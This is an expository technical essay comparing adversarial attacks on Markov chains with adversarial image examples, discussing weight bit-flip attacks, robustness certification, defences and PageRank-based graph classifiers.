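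The deadline affects this ranking. The shortest route takes four moves, which leaves the robot two spare steps, and going back one cell and returning uses both. Without a deadline, the same detour would do harm only by exposing the robot to a hazard again, so cells where the attacker can only cause delay would matter less.

Oakley and colleagues observe that, as with adversarial images, small perturbations can cause large changes in the system. But in this grid, the largest loss from a single cell is only 2.4 times the budget at ε = 0.1, compared with 50 times in the example with repeated visits, because harm has little time to build up in six steps. In Oakley and colleagues' 5 by 5 grid, the robot has 200 steps and can pass through the controlled cells many times, which helps to explain the much greater losses there.

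## Where the comparison with adversarial images fails

Small changes add up by the same arithmetic in an image classifier and in a Markov chain. But the comparison also relies on assumptions about what the attacker changes and what counts as an error, and several of these hold for images but not for chains.

### The matrix as an input

Oakley and colleagues treat the transition matrix as the input, like the image given to a classifier. The matrix is an input to the model checker, which computes a satisfaction probability from it, but not to the running system. The sender in the message protocol does not receive a loss rate and react to it, because the loss rate is part of how the system works. The matrix's closest counterpart in a classifier is the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the classifier labels any image.

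Attacks on weights are a separate research subject. A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and memory faults can flip some of them. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack that reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 bits. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) pushed several language models below the accuracy of random guessing on two standard tests by flipping just one bit among the billions of weights in each model. They kept the altered weight within the normal range for its layer so that it would not stand out. This limit has much the same purpose as a budget on transition probabilities.

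Random damage to weights is usually much less harmful. In each of 500 trials, *Rotated Robustness* (2026) randomly flipped about three in every 10,000 weight bits of a small language model. Most trials hardly changed the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, but perplexity rose above 100 in 26 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst. The paper then looked for single bits that could cause such a collapse on their own, which it calls single points of failure. A chain can have similar weak points, such as a transition to a hazard from a state the system visits many times.

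Weights are also an imperfect match, since flipping one bit can change a weight by a large amount. Oakley and colleagues excluded attacks on an agent's policy for a related reason. They wanted to study continuous changes, and replacing one action with another changes a whole row of transition probabilities at once.

A budget also matters more when an attacker changes the system itself than when it changes an input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an attacker who could retrain an image classifier could trivially make it inaccurate. Likewise, an attacker with an unlimited budget could make every vulnerable state in a Markov chain transition directly to a hazard.

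The comparison does hold for the attacker's search problem. The attacker looks for the worst value of a function within a ball, whether its inputs are pixels, weights or probabilities. This is reason enough to borrow search methods from research on images, as Oakley and colleagues did, but it does not imply that other findings about images will hold for chains.

The connection is equally weak in the other direction. Krone and colleagues describe their attack on images as a Markov decision process in which the state is the image and the action is a perturbation. The state never changes and every episode ends after one step, so transition probabilities play no part in the attack. The decision process is only a way to apply a learning algorithm.

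### Whether the right answer changes

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes people would still give the altered image its original label. If they would, the classifier's new answer is wrong.

When a structure-preserving attacker with a budget of 0.1 changes the message protocol, the true probability of delivery within four steps falls from 0.99 to 0.96. A model checker that receives the attacked matrix correctly returns 0.96, whereas a classifier that receives an adversarial image mislabels it.

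One can reply that the error is in the designer's assessment from before the attack. The designer calculated 0.99 and still relies on that figure after the attack has made it wrong. Oakley and colleagues base their comparison on this point.

The reply works, but it makes the attacked chain resemble a less familiar kind of adversarial image. Tramèr and colleagues also study invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a small change alters an image's true label but not the classifier's answer. For example, changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 that a classifier still reads as a 3. The attacked chain fits this definition if the designer's old figure is treated as the classifier's answer and the actual satisfaction probability as the true label.

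Such images can defeat even a classifier with a proof of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits that was proven to give the correct original label for 87% of test images, however the pixels were changed, as long as none changed by more than 0.4. They then altered digits within this limit so that people would read them differently. People switched labels on 37% of the images altered by a program and 88% of those altered by hand. The proof was still valid, but the original label was often no longer correct, and the classifier agreed with people on only 60% of the first group and 12% of the second.

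For a chain, the remedy is to measure the transition probabilities again and rerun the model checker. For images, only people can do the equivalent check. A better distance might avoid this problem if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. However, Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as classifying every image correctly, because anyone who had one could give each new image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

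### Whether small changes go unnoticed

In research on images, ε is usually a rough proxy for what people fail to see. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that attacks with the common budget of 8/255 scored 0.067 on average on a standard measure of perceived difference, compared with 0.006 for resaving the image as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping it by two pixels and resizing it. Some of the attacked images looked different on close inspection. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts voted on which changes were imperceptible and accepted a maximum distance of 16/255, twice the common budget.

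Some changes that people hardly notice are also far outside the ball. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of shifting a whole image by one pixel. At a sharp edge between black and white, this changes a pixel's value by 1, about 32 times the budget of 8/255.

A person may see an altered image only once, without the original beside it. The defender of a Markov chain relies on statistical evidence rather than visual inspection, and that evidence accumulates as the system runs. An attacked protocol, for example, produces new evidence with every message.

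Oakley and colleagues say they chose small budgets because attackers want to escape detection, but some of their budgets are too large to go unnoticed. The largest budget for the message protocol, 0.5, would raise a loss rate from 0.1 to 0.6. By the calculation in the section on distances, each attempt then provides 0.75 nats of evidence, so a defender who knows both rates would reach odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of an attack after about nine attempts.

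Gilmer and colleagues also question whether attackers on image classifiers need to make small changes at all. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could see, and found no convincing case. Most attackers face other limits:

| What limits the attacker | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| the content must survive | someone illegally streams a boxing match, and viewers put up with obvious cropping |
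| the result must not arouse suspicion | a banned person wears a disguise to get past face recognition and guards |
| the input must do its job | spam has to advertise something, and malware has to run |
| nothing | a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone with any image or mask |

Gilmer and colleagues dispute a common justification for studying small changes, that an attacker might subtly alter a stop sign to make a self-driving car crash. They reply that the attacker could more easily knock the sign over. A safe car must handle a missing sign anyway, because signs also blow down in the wind.

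Later work has mostly supported this criticism. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers get past machine learning systems with simple tactics, and call for threat models that take the attacker's costs into account. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detectors, whose gradients an outsider cannot see. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, conclude that many threats do not justify the cost of a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or a measure outside the model works better.

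Rando and colleagues give the best argument for limiting perturbations to a ball. They regard robustness within the ball as necessary but not sufficient for security. The precise limit also let researchers compare attacks and defences quantitatively. Rando and colleagues think work on language models has lost this advantage, because it usually places no limit on the attacker's inputs and has no exact definition of a harmful answer.

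The framework for chains is less exposed to the criticism because it limits the attacker with a list of vulnerable transitions as well as with ε, which can be as large as 1. A designer of the message protocol can represent the equivalent of knocking over a stop sign by giving the attacker full control of *try*, which lets it stop all deliveries. The criticism still applies to a designer who chooses a small ε only because research on images does so.

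### One altered image and one altered chain

An attack on an image usually causes one error. The attacker has to compute a new perturbation for the next image, and the classifier still handles everyone else's images correctly. But a changed transition matrix affects every run until someone repairs the system. If the message protocol handles 10,000 messages a day, a drop in timely delivery from 0.99 to 0.96 makes 300 more of them late.

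A successful adversarial image makes the classifier fail on the chosen input, but the attacker on the chain has less control over any single run. At a budget of 0.1, 96% of messages still arrive on time, and the attacker cannot choose which ones are late. Such an attack suits someone who wants to make a service worse, but it is a poor way to stop a particular message.

Some attacks on classifiers do affect many inputs. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors when added to many images. Altering a model's weights also affects many inputs, and the same alteration can harm other models. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) examines systems that process both images and text and reuse an existing language model as a component. Flipping a bit selected using only the language model lowered the accuracy of these larger systems by at least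 half in the tested cases.

The meaning of a robustness figure depends on whether the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each input or must use the same one for all of them. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) calls robustness to a shared perturbation "collective robustness". Suppose a classifier mislabels half of all images when a certain pixel becomes brighter, and the other half when it becomes darker. An attacker who can choose the change for each image causes an error every time, while one who must make the same change to all images succeeds only half the time.

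The published accuracies of image classifiers under attack are measured with the attacker choosing a new perturbation for each image, so they correspond more closely to an adaptive attacker on a chain. The fixed attackers of Oakley and colleagues correspond to a universal perturbation, because they use one matrix for every run. Comparing a classifier's accuracy under attack with a chain's satisfaction probability under a fixed attack would therefore overstate the chain's robustness relative to the classifier's.

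### Surprising and predictable weaknesses

Adversarial images surprised researchers, who still disagree about their cause. One of the hardest facts to explain is that the same altered image often fools several models. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that this can happen even when the networks were trained independently.

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, that many small effects add up in a nearly linear model, is one of several. Ilyas and colleagues proposed another in 2019, which Tramèr and colleagues take up. On this view, ordinary images contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse. A network trained for accuracy learns to use these patterns, which people don't use. Different networks learn the same patterns from similar data, which would explain why attacks transfer between them. *Most Convolutional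 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) looks for the cause in the networks themselves and argues that most networks of a type common in image recognition have this weakness. Rando and colleagues say the field still does not fully understand why these vulnerabilities exist.

A chain poses no such puzzle, because a designer can calculate the sensitivity to every transition from visit counts and success probabilities. Attacks also transfer between protocols with similar matrices, because their visit counts and values are similar too, so the same changes do the most harm in both. An attacker with only a rough model of the protocol can still tell that it should lower the probability of *try* → *delivered*.

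A weakness that is easy to calculate can still surprise the designer. In a model with millions of states, nobody can see in advance which rows the system visits most often. In the 3 by 3 grid, the starting cell hardly mattered until the attacker could add transitions, and then it mattered more than the cell next to a hazard. The formula also depends on the model being right, so it can't identify a weakness in a state that the designer left out.

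### The difficulty of proving robustness

Proving that a classifier is robust around an image requires showing that no image in the ball changes its output. Gilmer and colleagues note that this is NP-hard in general. Many networks use rectified linear units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For these networks, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some permitted input violates a requirement is NP-complete.

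If one knew which units receive a positive number, the network would be a linear function and a linear program could find the worst image. But the attacker's choice of image can change the sign at many units, and 50 such units allow up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of signs.

For plain reachability with a separate budget for each row, computing the exact worst case for a chain takes only polynomial time. Transition probabilities are never negative, so making success less likely from one state can never make it more likely from another. The attacker can therefore choose the worst row for each state independently. This doesn't carry over to a neural network because its weights can be negative, so raising the output of one unit may lower the final score along one path and raise it along another.

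Ignoring this can loosen a bound even in a small network. Suppose two units both compute max(0, x) from the same input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network outputs the first minus the second. The output is always 0. A method that considers each unit separately would allow the first to be 0 while the second is 1, giving a lower bound of −1. This bound is safe but too pessimistic, as is the rectangular extension for a jammer that has to raise every loss rate by the same amount. Many robustness proofs for networks rely on approximations of this general kind.

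The contrast with chains holds only for simple cases. A total budget, linked rows or nested formulas can make chains hard to analyse too.

Researchers on both subjects often search for attacks instead of proving that none exists, so they are prone to similar errors. Gilmer and colleagues report that, by 2018, three papers had shown that 18 published defences for classifiers were weaker than reported. Gilmer and colleagues recommend checking for "hardness inversion", where a system seems to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one. A stronger attacker can always do at least as much harm, so this shows that the search has failed. The same check works for chains. If the loss found by a search falls when ε rises, the search has missed a worse attack. The results of Oakley and colleagues pass this test, but a search can pass it and still miss the worst attack.

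### Defences

The main defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues report that the usual ten-step attack on each training image makes a training step take nine times as much computation. They trained their best classifier on 300 million synthetic images, and it correctly classified 74% of attacked CIFAR-10 images. Many defences that need less computation failed as soon as someone designed an attack against them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts more than 50 published defences that failed this way.

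The designer of a chain has no training procedure to change, but can protect components so that an attacker can't alter their transition probabilities. How much this helps depends on the budget, as the chain of ten relays shows. Each relay forwards a message with probability 0.99, and the attacker can lower this to 0.98.

| Protected relays | Attacker who can weaken every other relay | Attacker who can weaken only one relay |
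|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.817 | 0.895 |
| 5 | 0.860 | 0.895 |
| 9 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.904 |

Protecting five relays halves the harm the first attacker can do but makes no difference to the second, who picks one of the others. A designer facing the second attacker must protect all ten relays or spend the money on something else, such as a second route.

The designer of an image classifier has few such choices because they cannot lock individual pixels. Defences against altered weights are a closer match. *BitFlipScope*, for example, finds and restores corrupted parts of a language model, much as an operator would find and replace a faulty relay.

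When an agent chooses actions, the designer can also choose a policy for the worst case, which is a problem of the same form as adversarial training. But if each row has its own perturbation set, the robust Bellman equation gives an exact guarantee against every attacker within those sets. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee, because it only prepares the classifier for the attacks used in training. Both defences can fail against an attacker the designer did not model. Oakley and colleagues leave the design of robust systems to future work, although the theory of robust decision processes already covers part of it.

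### Graph classifiers based on PageRank

In one type of classifier, an adversarial example is a change to a Markov chain. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) studies classifiers that label the nodes of a graph, for instance by assigning a subject to each paper in a citation network. The graph is part of the classifier's input, and adding a citation does not change what a paper is about, so two assumptions that fail for the message protocol hold here.

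The classifier first uses a neural network to score every node for each class from that node's features alone. To classify a node, it then takes a weighted average of the scores across the graph, with weights from personalised PageRank. In this method, a walker starts at the node to be classified. At each step it follows a random link with probability α, and otherwise jumps back to the start. Each node's weight is the long-run share of time that the walker spends there.

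For each node, let the margin be the score for the correct class minus the score for a rival class. The classifier chooses correctly between the two classes if the weighted average of these margins is positive. Suppose α is 0.85 and the target node has a margin of 0.5. The target links to node *a*, with a margin of 2, and node *b*, with a margin of 1. A third node, *c*, has a margin of −4, and *a*, *b* and *c* link only to themselves. The walker spends 15% of its time at the target and divides the rest equally among the nodes the target links to.

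| Attack | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| none | 0.15 · 0.5 + 0.85 · 1.5 = 1.35 |
| remove the link to *a* | 0.15 · 0.5 + 0.85 · 1 = 0.93 |
| add a link to *c* | 0.15 · 0.5 − 0.85 · 0.33 = −0.21 |

An attacker who can change only one link can cause an error by adding a link but not by removing one. The added link changes a whole row of the walker's transition matrix because each of the three links now has probability ⅓.

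In a real graph, the number of possible combinations of links is astronomical. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid trying them all by treating the attack as a decision process. Each node is a state, and an action is a choice of which vulnerable links to include. The reward r(i) for visiting node i is its margin with the sign reversed, so the attacker wants to maximise it. For a given graph, they solve the linear equations

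x(i) = r(i) + α · (average of x over the nodes that i links to).

Here x(i) is the expected total reward from node i until the walker jumps back. Adding a link from i to j helps the attacker if x(j) is above the current average, and removing one helps if x(j) is below it. At each node, the algorithm makes the changes that help the attacker most within the node's budget. It then solves the equations again, and repeats until the links stop changing. This is policy iteration, and it finds the exact worst case in polynomial time. If the weighted average is still positive for every rival class, this certifies that no permitted attack can change the node's label. Otherwise, the algorithm has found an adversarial example.

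The best changes do not depend on where the walker starts, because x(i) does not. The worst graph for one node is therefore also the worst for every other node with the same correct class and rival class. The citation network Cora-ML has 2,995 nodes in seven classes, so at most 49 runs of the algorithm cover every node. With 10,000 vulnerable links, each run takes a few rounds and a few seconds.

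A limit on the total number of changes makes the problem hard again, because it then includes the problem of choosing a fixed number of pages to link to one's own page to maximize its PageRank. Researchers have shown that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist even for finding solutions arbitrarily close to the best one. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore compute a lower bound with a linear program. A positive bound still proves that a node is robust, but a negative bound doesn't settle whether it is.

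In their experiments, many more nodes were robust when the attacker could only remove links than when it could also add them. Lowering α made more nodes robust and reduced accuracy by at most half a percent. This fits the sensitivity formula for chains, because a walker that jumps back sooner visits fewer altered rows. Training the classifier to increase its worst-case margins raised the share of certified nodes by about 13%. On the citation network Citeseer, it also raised a standard classification score, measured without an attack, from 0.70 to as much as 0.73, whereas training image classifiers for robustness usually lowers their accuracy on ordinary images.

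Later work has extended these certificates to other attackers. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) weights adding a link differently from removing one, which suits an attacker who finds one easier than the other. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) covers changes made before training. Its method, PGNNCert, divides the graph into parts and trains on those parts. It can tolerate up to 25 arbitrary changes to the links when classifying nodes. Using more parts lets it tolerate more changes but lowers its accuracy when there is no attack.

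*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) compares such methods with a classifier that ignores the links. Changing the links cannot affect that classifier, just as no attack can make a sender that always waits any worse. Unlike the sender, the classifier still gets many answers right, and in this comparison it did better than the version of PGNNCert that the researchers tested against changed links.
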